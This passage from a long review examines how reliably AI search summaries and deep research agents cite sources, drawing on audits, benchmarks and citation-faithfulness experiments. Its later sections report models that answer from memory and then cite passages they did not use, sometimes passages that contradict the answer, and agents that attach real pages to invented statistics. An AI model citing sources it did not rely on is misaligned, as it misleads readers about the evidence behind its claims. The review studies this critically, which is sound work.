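Unreadable pages can't explain the gap, because the two studies handle them in ways that bring their support rates closer together. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as unsupported even when the missing evidence might have been on a social media page they had not downloaded. Agnoli and colleagues kept a statement with an unreadable page if another page supported it, but dropped it if none did. That removes only possible failures, which raises the support rate. HallOumi's pass rate of 47.1 percent would fall to 38.8 percent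 if all the dropped statements were unsupported and rise to 56.5 percent if all were supported.

HallOumi's strictness also explains only part of the 32-point gap. The correction allows for it, and the human coders themselves found no support for a third of the statements they read. Grok may have been too lenient, but it made too few mistakes in the human sample to explain a gap that large.

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes a third audit. Oumi, the company that makes HallOumi, used an improved version of it to check AI Overviews for short questions with a single factual answer. The cited text supported 67 percent of 4,876 claims, a rate closer to that of the health audit even though the questions were simple. Oumi compared the claims only with the exact extracts that Google's links pointed to, so support elsewhere on a page didn't count. The company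 also sells tools for building such checkers, and people checked only a small sample of the verdicts.

Google may have changed its system between the audits, too. Oumi ran the same 158 questions before and after an upgrade from the Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 89 to 94 percent, but the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52 to 38 percent. The sample is small, but it is the only evidence here of how an upgrade affects support.

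The most likely explanation for the gap is a combination of differences in the units, the choice of pages and the questions. Running both checkers on both sets of overviews, changing one rule at a time, would test this. Both teams have published their code and data, so it would not be especially hard.

In a historian's list of fifty cited claims about historical cases, five or six would lack support at the first audit's rate and about 22 at the second's.

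### Do good sources and correct answers go with support?

Xu and colleagues conclude that a cited website's credibility is largely independent of how well it supports the claim. Their results by topic show at most a loose connection. Science overviews cited the most credible websites but ranked below health overviews for support. Sports overviews cited slightly more credible websites than health overviews, but their support was only about average.

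The audits disagree about how good the sources are. Xu and colleagues rated websites from 0 to 1, using a score that combines expert and public ratings. Pages in the overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the ordinary results on the same page. When they restricted the comparison to websites that also had a rating based on links between news sites, the gap shrank to 0.005 by the original score, and the link-based rating showed no significant difference. A likely reason is that social media and other user-generated pages made up 41 percent of the ordinary results, compared with 14 percent in the overviews, and many of these pages may have dropped out of the restricted comparison.

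Agnoli and colleagues instead checked the pages themselves for signs of quality, such as a qualified author, a list of references and a visible date. Pages cited in the overviews did slightly worse than the top five ordinary results on four of six criteria. This doesn't directly contradict the other finding, because the topics were different and a respected website can have an unsigned page, but it does mean that a credible domain name is a poor substitute for reading the page.

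Some cited pages may be AI-written. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) searched for such pages among the citations that four AI search engines gave for 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* reports that a detector in the audit by Allaham and Diakopoulos classed about 16 percent of 19,154 pages as AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, so the true share is uncertain. If a model stated a medieval wage from memory and someone published its answer, a second model could cite that page, and an entailment checker would mark the claim as fully supported.

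A supported answer can also be wrong because its sources conflict. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a *New York Times* article about Oumi's audit reprinted in the *Miami Herald*, reports that Google's overview dated the opening of the Bob Marley museum to 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986, and Jamaica's *Daily Gleaner* reported it the next day. Of the three pages cited, one gave no date, another was inexact, and the third, from Wikipedia, gave both 1986 and 1987. A checker could approve the wrong date if it passes a sentence as soon as one extract implies it. Xu and colleagues' "ambiguous" label is designed to catch such conflicts.

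Evidence is mixed on whether better-supported answers are more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.1, to score the overviews against criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy, and these scores were almost uncorrelated with the support rate (correlation 0.01). Overviews with and without citations scored about the same on accuracy and completeness combined.

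Agnoli and colleagues offer several explanations. Google's model may have answered mainly from recall, or written the answer first and looked for citations afterward. The way the answers were measured may also be responsible. Omissions accounted for 89 percent of the accuracy points the overviews lost, and a checker that examines only what an answer contains can't detect them. HallOumi's judgments also differed from people's on about a fifth of statements, which would make any real relation harder to see.

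On Oumi's simpler questions, support did vary with accuracy. The cited text supported about two thirds of the claims in overviews with the correct answer, compared with about half in overviews with the wrong answer. Google told reporters that the test, which OpenAI created, contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Errors in the official answers would affect the accuracy scores but not the support rate, because support is judged only against the cited text. Even among the correct overviews, 57 percent contained at least one unsupported claim, so the other claims need checking even when the main answer is right.

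### Earlier tests measured different things

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, by Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), was the foundational audit of whether AI search engines' citations support their answers. Xu and colleagues mention it among earlier audits that found high rates of unsupported claims.

Two tests from 2025 produced alarming figures that readers can easily mistake for the share of citations that support an answer. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, reports one by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Researchers gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, and error rates ranged from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. Across the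 200 queries to Grok 3, 154 citations led to error pages.

This test measured whether the tools could find where a quotation came from, not whether a page supports a claim. The researchers deliberately chose extracts that an ordinary Google search could trace. The task is relevant to historians, who often need to trace quotations, but the tools are now old. They rarely indicated that they had failed, which may still matter. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and indicated doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses.

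For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (an association of public broadcasters) and the BBC had journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rate 2,709 answers to news questions. The answers came from the free versions of four assistants and were collected in May and June 2025. The journalists found significant problems with sourcing in 31 percent of them. The rate was 72 percent for Gemini, 24 percent for ChatGPT, and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity.

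The 31 percent includes answers with no sources, answers that made false or uncheckable claims about their sources, and answers with claims that the cited page didn't support. It is a share of whole answers, so one serious problem is enough for an answer to be counted. A rate per claim would probably be much lower. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 58 percent of overviews had at least one unsupported claim. That figure is also a share of whole answers, so it doesn't show that Google's sourcing got worse after 2025.

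In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51 percent in its first study to 37 percent in the second. The broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. The audits of AI Overviews are the closest successors from 2026, but they cover one Google product instead of four assistants and use automatic checkers instead of journalists.

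### Do readers open the cited pages?

A citation helps catch an unsupported claim only if someone checks the source. Agnoli and colleagues, citing a 2025 analysis by the Pew Research Center, report that people rarely check an overview against its sources. They also cite research showing that people trust an AI answer more when it has citations. These findings suggest that citations may increase trust in unsupported claims as well as supported ones.

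Xu and colleagues describe a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026) in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38 percent. Searches that ended without any click rose by 33 percent, and users were no more satisfied. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimated that overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15 percent. These figures don't measure how often people open a cited page, but they suggest that fewer people read the sources after seeing a summary. Some of those who don't click may have wanted only a quick fact, while someone collecting evidence for a historical pattern has more reason to open the sources.

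It helps to save an answer before checking it, because a reader who returns a week later to check a wage figure could find a different answer with different sources. In Xu and colleagues' audit, when the same search produced an overview on two different dates, the wording was identical in 0.06 percent of cases. On average, 16 percent of the web addresses cited in either version appeared in both. These were trending searches, many about current events, so overviews about the Black Death may change less.

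## Do long AI research reports cite more reliably?

A question like whether plague raised wages wherever it struck needs more evidence than a short search summary can hold. People can instead use a deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Tests haven't shown that the citations in these reports are consistently more reliable than those in shorter answers, although some reports look thorough because they have more than a hundred. Each extra step between a web page and the finished report is another chance to lose the connection between a claim and its source.

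### From web page to report

*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reduces the design to three actions: search, fetch a page, and stop. A search returns a list of results, each with a title, an address and a short extract. The agent fetches the pages that look useful, adds their text to a pool of evidence *D* = {*d*₁, …, *dₙ*}, and repeats the process until it stops. A model then writes the report *r* from the question *q* and the pool:

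*r* = *f*(*q*, *D*)

In practice, the model that writes the report often works from notes instead of the pages themselves. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source systems that divide the work in this way. A searcher finds pages and condenses them, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. This invented example shows how a claim about wages could change along the way:

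| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Web page 4 | Real wages in Cairo were higher in 1385 than in 1323, but lower in 1430. |
| Searcher's summary | After the plague, real wages in Cairo rose and later fell. |
| Researcher's note | Egyptian real wages rose after the plague. [4] |
| Report | The plague raised real wages across the Middle East. [4] |

Each version stays fairly close to the one before it, and the citation still leads to a real page about the right subject, but that page doesn't support the sentence in the report.

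Hirsch and colleagues traced a false claim about the US Space Force to a search tool's summary. The summary described plans to share tracking data with civilian users, but none of the retrieved pages mentioned such plans. The researcher's note repeated the claim and attached the pages' URLs, and the final report kept both. The later steps added nothing false, so comparing the report with the notes would not have revealed the error.

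### Long reports compared with shorter answers

Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, compared deep research agents with ordinary models that could search the web. Specialists wrote 100 research tasks in 22 fields. A judging model paired each cited statement in a report with its web address and decided whether the page supported it:

citation accuracy = supported pairs ÷ all pairs of a statement and an address

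They calculated this for each report and averaged the results. The reports date from April and May 2025.

| System | Type | Citation accuracy | Supported citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model with search | 81.8% | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | Agent | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | Model with search | 88.4% | 4.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | Agent | 78.0% | 40.8 |
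| Perplexity Sonar Pro | Model with search | 78.7% | 14.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | Agent | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Model with search | 93.7% | 32.5 |

The two Gemini systems make the fairest comparison because they share a model. The agent's reports had more than three times as many supported citations as the shorter answers, with the same accuracy. That implies roughly 25 unsupported citations per report, compared with 7 per shorter answer. OpenAI's agent was less accurate than its search model, while Perplexity's was more accurate than its own, so length had no consistent effect. Correcting for the judge's disagreements with people on a sample of 100 pairs would only move OpenAI's 78.0 percent to about 79.5, so the judge's mistakes matter little here.

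Citation accuracy covers only cited statements, so an agent can score well by leaving doubtful claims uncited. *DREAM* (2026) reports near-zero citation scores for two open-source agents, mainly because they rarely cited sources. One of them still led the comparison on writing and reasoning, so a reader could easily mistake its reports for well-sourced ones.

The measure can also be too harsh. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that a claim that draws on several sources may fail when a judge checks each source alone. A sentence comparing wages in Cairo and Murcia could fail twice, once for each city's page, even if the two pages together fully supported it. Such sentences are common in reports on historical patterns.

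*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) found that citation accuracy fell for most systems when the prompts included stricter requirements for facts and citations.

### Working links to pages that don't support the claim

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, got much lower results from newer models. They had 14 models research questions from DeepResearch Bench and from BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. Then they checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was about the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts. The table shows seven of the models:

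| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 frontier models, more than 94 percent of links opened and more than 80 percent of pages were on topic, but only 39 to 77 percent of citations passed the fact check. A reader who clicks a link and skims the page would therefore miss most of the problems. The three open-source models produced a cited report for at most 40 percent of the questions.

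Onweller and colleagues call the last measure "factual accuracy", but it tests whether the cited page supports the claim, so a true claim that is absent from the page counts as a failure. "Uncertain" verdicts also count as failures. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been intended to cover.

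The judge of topical relevance received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues describe this limit only for that judge, but both judges worked from the same downloaded pages. If the limit also applied to the judge that checked facts, that judge would have treated evidence further down a page as absent. An article's opening usually makes its topic clear, but a wage table may come thousands of words later, so the limit could produce this combination of high relevance and low support.

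The sample may also be smaller than it appears. The study used 130 questions, but the shares of questions that produced a cited report, such as 16.7 and 93.3 percent, fit 30 questions per model and can't come from 130. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand to calibrate it, but they don't give its error rate, so readers can't correct the support rates for its mistakes. The wide gap between the share of links that open and the share that support the claim is probably real, but the exact support rates are much less certain. These rates also don't show that citations have got worse since DeepResearch Bench, because the scoring rules differ.

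### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, which are mostly searches and page visits, for two models. The share of citations that passed the check on facts fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
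| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links worked and pages were on topic at least 92 percent of the time at every depth. The researchers attribute the fall in citation accuracy to information overload, since a model with more pages to combine more often attaches a fact to the wrong page.

The number of citations behind each percentage isn't reported, but each percentage is possible only with certain totals. For Claude Opus 4.6, the smallest possible totals are 49 citations at 50 calls and 47 at 70, and the 80 percent at two calls could be four citations out of five. If the totals are that small, chance could account for much of Claude's decline. GPT-5.4's decline is harder to explain by chance, because its percentages require at least 98 citations at 10 calls and 120 at 150.

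Overload may be only part of the cause, though. A model limited to two calls probably makes a few simple claims, each from one page. A model with 150 calls can write sentences that combine information from several pages, and the test checks each citation separately. To isolate the effect of searching, researchers would need to give the models the same list of claims to support at every search depth.

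Someone studying wages across ten regions needs more than two searches. Running a separate short search for each region might avoid some of the problem, but nobody has tested that here, and the researcher would still have to combine the results.

### Invented and dead web addresses

A citation may also lead nowhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked 23,269 web addresses from ten of the systems in DeepResearch Bench, using the same 2025 reports. If an address didn't open, they looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. They classed a dead address with a saved copy as stale and one without as hallucinated, or invented:

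invented addresses = addresses that don't open − those with an archived copy

| System | Doesn't open | Classed as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with search, at 10.7 percent compared with 4.8 percent. But they tested only two agents, and nearly three quarters of the agents' addresses came from Gemini's. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight models with search. The researchers suggest that it may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't confirm this. Systems can prevent invented addresses altogether by having the model cite a numbered passage and using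 software to fill in the address.

Rao and colleagues also describe their rates as conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful. If a real page disappeared before the Wayback Machine saved it, the formula counts its address as invented, which raises the rate. They acknowledge this but argue that other choices lower the rate by more. For example, they didn't count pages that blocked their software as dead. But when they opened a sample of such pages from a second dataset in an automated browser, 99.7 percent were not dead, so this choice can't have caused them to miss many invented addresses.

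The same browser check also found that about half of the addresses with connection errors, and 99 percent of those that had blocked the software for sending too many requests, were not dead. The main count generally treats both kinds as dead, so it would overcount invented addresses by including any that lacked an archived copy. It can also miss invented addresses, because some websites return a page for any address. The 3 to 13 percent is therefore a rough estimate that could be too high or too low.

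The archive's coverage is also uneven. It is probably less likely to have saved pages from a small local-history website than from a major newspaper, so the method may more often mistake the local site's dead pages for invented ones.

The second dataset, ExpertQA, has questions from specialists in 32 fields, including history. Across three models, 8.2 percent of 168,021 addresses didn't open. The rates for four fields were:

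| Field | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | All three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theology | 11.3% | 10.2% | 11.7% | 11.4% |
| Classical Studies | 7.1% | 7.6% | 13.8% | 11.1% |
| History | 6.8% | 3.9% | 10.1% | 8.3% |
| Business | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% | 5.4% |

Theology had the highest rate of addresses that didn't open and Classical Studies the second highest, while History was about average. These rates cover all addresses that didn't open, not just invented ones. The researchers also took the addresses from the search tools' records, which can include pages that a model never cited. The differences between fields therefore probably reflect how long web pages survive more than how often models invent addresses.

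Dead links are relatively easy to fix. Rao and colleagues built an address checker called urlhealth and gave the three models access to it while they answered 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The share of addresses confirmed as broken fell from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1, from 6.1 to 0.1 percent for Gemini and from 4.9 to 0.8 percent for Claude. The checker couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent. If about a ninth of those were dead, as in the browser check, the broken share would rise by one or two percentage points. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the checker but kept proposing addresses the checker had already flagged, and 7.5 percent of the links in its final answers were still broken.

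The checker doesn't test whether a page supports the claim. When a model replaces a dead link, it has to find a live page to support a sentence it has already written, and the experiment didn't measure how well the new pages support those sentences.

### Which stage introduces the errors?

To find where support breaks down, Hirsch and colleagues compared what each part of a system wrote with the material it had received. They counted four kinds of mistake:

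- The sentence goes beyond the material.
- The sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- The material had a citation, but the sentence has none.
- The sentence has citations, but they leave out a source it needs.

A model did the checking, and its verdicts matched people's on 76 percent of 50 sentences. The table gives the share of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake, from 20 DeepResearch Bench questions:

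| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | not tested |
| Summaries of one page | none | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Summaries of several pages | 62.0% | none | none |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter's draft | none | 61.6% | none |
| Orchestrator's report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Systems handle single pages well and make far more mistakes when they combine pages. In MS-Agent, the weakest model, GPT-5 nano, summarized single pages almost perfectly, while the stronger GPT-5 mini made mistakes in nearly half of the sentences sampled from its notes. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a summary of one page has only one source and can hardly cite the wrong one. Still, a claim about a historical pattern depends on combining evidence from many places, which these systems did worst.

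Citations supported 58.7 percent of the sentences that needed them in AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5 percent in MS-Agent's and 7.1 percent in TrajectoryKit's. Some of MS-Agent's citations were codes for its own internal notes, which readers could not open. TrajectoryKit, which ran a small model at every stage, often cited real pages for invented statistics.

Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7 percent of the errors in AI-Q's reports to the orchestrator. That figure may overstate the orchestrator's share, because the tracing works backward from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If the researcher made up a claim and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the error would count only against the orchestrator.

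They then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. One replaced the researcher's notes with the raw extracts from the cited pages. The other added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without citations.

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% |

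The quality scores for the reports barely changed. The gains in recall are promising but uncertain, since each recall figure has a standard error of 3 to 4 points. Both changes are easy to make, though, and extracts also let a historian read the original wording.

The added instruction also seems to have replaced some errors with others. Sentences that had lost their citations fell from 48 to 13 percent of the orchestrator's errors, but citation errors of all kinds fell only from 70 to 60 percent. The other two kinds of citation error therefore grew from about 22 to 47 percent. The orchestrator may have started adding citations that covered only part of a sentence.

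### Finding the right documents

*DRACO* (2026), a test from the search company Perplexity, comes closer to a historian's concern with primary sources. Its 100 tasks come from requests by Perplexity's users, and specialists helped write about 39 criteria per task. About five of these concern citations, and they mostly reward citing the original documents. Citation quality scores ranged from 42 to 65 percent. These aren't support rates, because a report can cite the right document for a claim that the document doesn't support.

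On this measure, a deep research system did score higher. Perplexity's agent scored 64.6 percent using Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 56.2 percent for the same model with ordinary search and code tools. With Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 62.5 and 42.1 percent. Perplexity was testing its own product on its own benchmark, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence. Still, a well-designed agent plausibly finds more of the documents specialists expect, even if its citations support individual sentences no better.

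Newer models have much higher overall scores. Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a public leaderboard last updated on June 23, 2026, lists Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best system in the original study. But Anthropic graded its own model and used a different judge from the original study. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent with one judge and 58.8 percent with another. The leaderboard doesn't list citation quality separately, so the rise could have come entirely from better facts, analysis or presentation.

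## Does the model use the documents it cites?

Suppose a research agent recalls that plague reached England in 1348 and then picks a page with that date to cite. An auditor who compares the claim with the page can't detect this post-rationalization, because the dates would also match if the model had taken the date from the page.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) introduced the idea of a faithful citation and set out two conditions for it. If researchers alter the fact in the cited passage, a faithful model should change its answer or rely on other evidence. If they add irrelevant text to a different passage, the model's citations should stay the same.

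How often a model could answer without the documents depends on the question. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a DeepSeek model with no documents answered 37 percent of 3,869 benchmark questions exactly right. Recall is much less likely to be enough for harder questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared agents on 366 questions where some had found the key evidence and others hadn't. Agents that found it were right 73.8 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for those that missed it. By analogy, post-rationalization is a real possibility for the year the plague reached England, but much less likely for an unskilled worker's pay in Cairo in 1385.

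### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues tested whether irrelevant text can attract a citation. Their model was Command R+, which the company Cohere built for answering from documents. The test has four steps:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it named Carl Weathers and cited two passages.
2. The researchers copy the cited words, here "Carl Weathers", onto the end of a passage that has nothing to do with the claim. In this case it was an article about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
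3. The model answers the question again with the doctored passage in its prompt.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the doctored passage for the same words.

It did, alongside the two original passages. The results varied with the kind of passage they had doctored:

| Doctored passage | Trials | Same words in the new answer | Doctored passage cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for a different question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
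| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before, for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The percentages leave out trials in which the copied words didn't reappear in the new answer, because there was no matching statement to compare. Counting every trial would lower them to 9, 39 and 35 percent. The percentages also cover only doctored trials, so they don't mean that 57 percent of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful, although Wallat and colleagues summarize the result that way.

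### What happens without the planted words?

A model might cite the doctored passage even if nobody had planted anything in it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control for this:

effect of planting = share of claims citing the passage with the planted words − share citing it without them

Khan and Bhuyan used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and required exactly one citation per sentence. The model therefore had to drop its original citation to cite the doctored passage, whereas Command R+ could add a bad source while keeping the good ones. In one trial, Qwen correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the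 article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

For passages that the search had returned but the model hadn't cited, the control rate is zero by design. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt, and the software always chose the most probable next word, so the original answer comes back. The measured effects were:

| Questions | Citations that moved | Effect of planting | 95% interval |
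|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% |

The first three sets draw on Wikipedia and the fourth on other web text. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven. That fits NQ and HAGRID, but the rate for QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The rates vary fivefold across four sets of general questions, so none of them can be assumed to hold for historical documents.

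The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another statement. If a trial counts as a failure whenever the doctored passage appears anywhere in the new answer, the failure rate is 79 to 90 percent. The control rate is 100 percent because the researchers chose passages that the model had already cited, so the high failure rate is not alarming by itself.

Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether reinforcement learning makes citations more faithful. They compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Across the four sets of questions, the agents' rates differed from the original model's by between −1.6 and +4.3 percentage points. The only statistically significant difference was that an agent called R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth.

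The experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. An improvement of that size would have halved the rate on NQ, so the experiment could have missed a modest one. The agents had also learned to run their own searches, but here they received five fixed passages. One agent declined to answer 42 percent of the NQ questions, compared with 30 percent for the original model. Still, the result is unsurprising, because an agent that answers correctly earns the same reward whichever passage it cites.

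Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalizing a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. That might work, but the model could learn to ignore planted words without relying any more on the passages it cites.

### What does a moved citation prove?

A citation that moves to the doctored passage shows that matching words influence which passage the model cites, but not that the original answer came from memory. The model may have written its sentence about Heath Ledger from the article and then chosen the wrong citation by looking for similar words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from the internal workings of another small model, whose choice of citations relied heavily on shallow cues such as matching names.

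Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that a model that cites the doctored passage could just be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words are in that passage. They didn't check by hand how often that explanation fits.

Wallat and colleagues tested whether the doctored passages could have supplied the answers. Given only the doctored passage, Command R+ produced the original words in 14 to 21 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 percent when given passages it had originally cited. The gap suggests that most doctored passages didn't contain the claim. But the model usually failed to reproduce the answer even from the original sources, and its wording changes between runs often enough to make any test of this kind less reliable.

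The test can also miss post-rationalization, because a model could recall an answer from memory, cite the passage that best matches it, and keep citing that passage after the researchers plant words elsewhere. The planting rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often models answer from memory.

Passages about wages after the Black Death use much the same words whether they concern Cairo, Florence or Murcia, so a model that cites by matching words could easily cite a passage about one city to support a sentence about another.

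### Changing a date in every passage

Abbas and colleagues test this by changing a fact in the retrieved passages. Their software finds a value, usually a date, that appears in both the model's answer and the passages. It replaces that value with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and reruns the question. The model used the passages if its new answer has the false value, and relied on memory if it repeats the original. The researchers discard answers that contain neither value or both, as well as questions that contain the original value.

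After one such change, a model answered that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967. Another change moved the founding of the Seljuk Empire from 1037 to 1866, but the model still answered 1037 and cited two passages that now said 1866.

The main test used 800 of ALCE's ambiguous factual questions for each model. The table shows how often the models answered from memory, and how often those answers carried a citation anyway:

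| Model | Weights | Answers from memory | Of those, with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 1.2% | 1 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 6.5% | 12 of 27 |
| Qwen2.5 | 3 billion | 8.3% | 36 of 38 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.2% | 35 of 35 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14 billion | 13.3% | 50 of 56 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 66 of 70 |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, though the differences among the top three are uncertain. The Llama model did so nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size. The four larger models attached citations to 89 to 100 percent of answers from memory and 93 to 98 percent of answers from the passages, so the presence of a citation is almost no help in judging where an answer came from.

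These rates depend heavily on the false date. Abbas and colleagues repeated the test with smaller and larger changes:

| Date moved by | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the main test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model is right to reject a passage that says the eleventh-century Seljuk empire began in 1866, so this example is a particularly weak test of whether the model normally relies on its passages. The smallest change is the fairest test because it gives the model the least reason to reject the passage. The software treated a number as a year only if it fell between 1600 and 2029 and scaled all other numbers up or down as quantities, so earlier dates could become absurd. This hardly affected the overall rates because few of the questions involved early dates, but anyone adapting the test for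 medieval history would have to fix it.

The rates also depended on the passages' titles and the number of worked examples in the prompt. An early version of the test left the titles unedited, so a model could still read the right year in a heading like "2016 Summer Olympics". Editing the titles too cut the 7-billion-weight Qwen model's rate from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. That model answered from memory 5.4 percent of the time with no worked examples and 12.6 percent with four.

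In 140 cases, about a quarter of its total, the largest Qwen model gave both the false date from the passages and the date from its memory, with a warning that the source looked wrong. Such answers are more useful than ones that simply follow the passages or ignore them. Abbas and colleagues count them as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate of answering from memory to 20.0 percent, up from 13.3.

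The method needs a number to replace, and many statements about history don't have one. It could not test a claim that wages rose because labor was scarce, for example. Only 132 of 800 answers to ALCE's how and why questions contained a suitable value. Of the 89 that gave a clear result, just four came from memory.

### Checkers that miss a changed date

Rerunning the model for every claim takes a lot of compute, so Abbas and colleagues looked for a way to detect answers from memory with less. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random answer from memory as more likely to be from memory than a random answer from the passages. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

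Abbas and colleagues tried four entailment checkers on six models. The scores ranged from 0.415 to 0.650 and averaged 0.532, which is indistinguishable from guessing. They conclude that checking whether a cited passage supports an answer can't, even in principle, detect that the model answered from memory, because such a model picks a passage that agrees with its answer.

That argument holds for ordinary post-rationalization, but it doesn't explain this result, because the researchers had changed the dates in the passages so that they no longer matched the model's memory. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage that contained the date they gave, compared with 96.5 percent of the cited answers from the passages. A competent checker should have separated the two groups easily, but the main checker gave the answers from memory a higher average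 support score, 0.329 compared with 0.214. The likelier explanation is that these small checkers detected the matching subject but missed the mismatched date. Anyone using a checker to audit historical claims should first test it on passages with altered dates.

The comparison of ten detectors includes one of those checkers. It gave these average scores across the six models:

| What the detector measures | Number of detectors | Average AUROC |
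|---|---|---|
| How much the passages change the model's prediction of the date itself | 2 | 0.79 |
| How much they change its prediction of the whole sentence | 2 | 0.67–0.70 |
| How the prediction changes when single passages are removed or kept | 4 | 0.59–0.67 |
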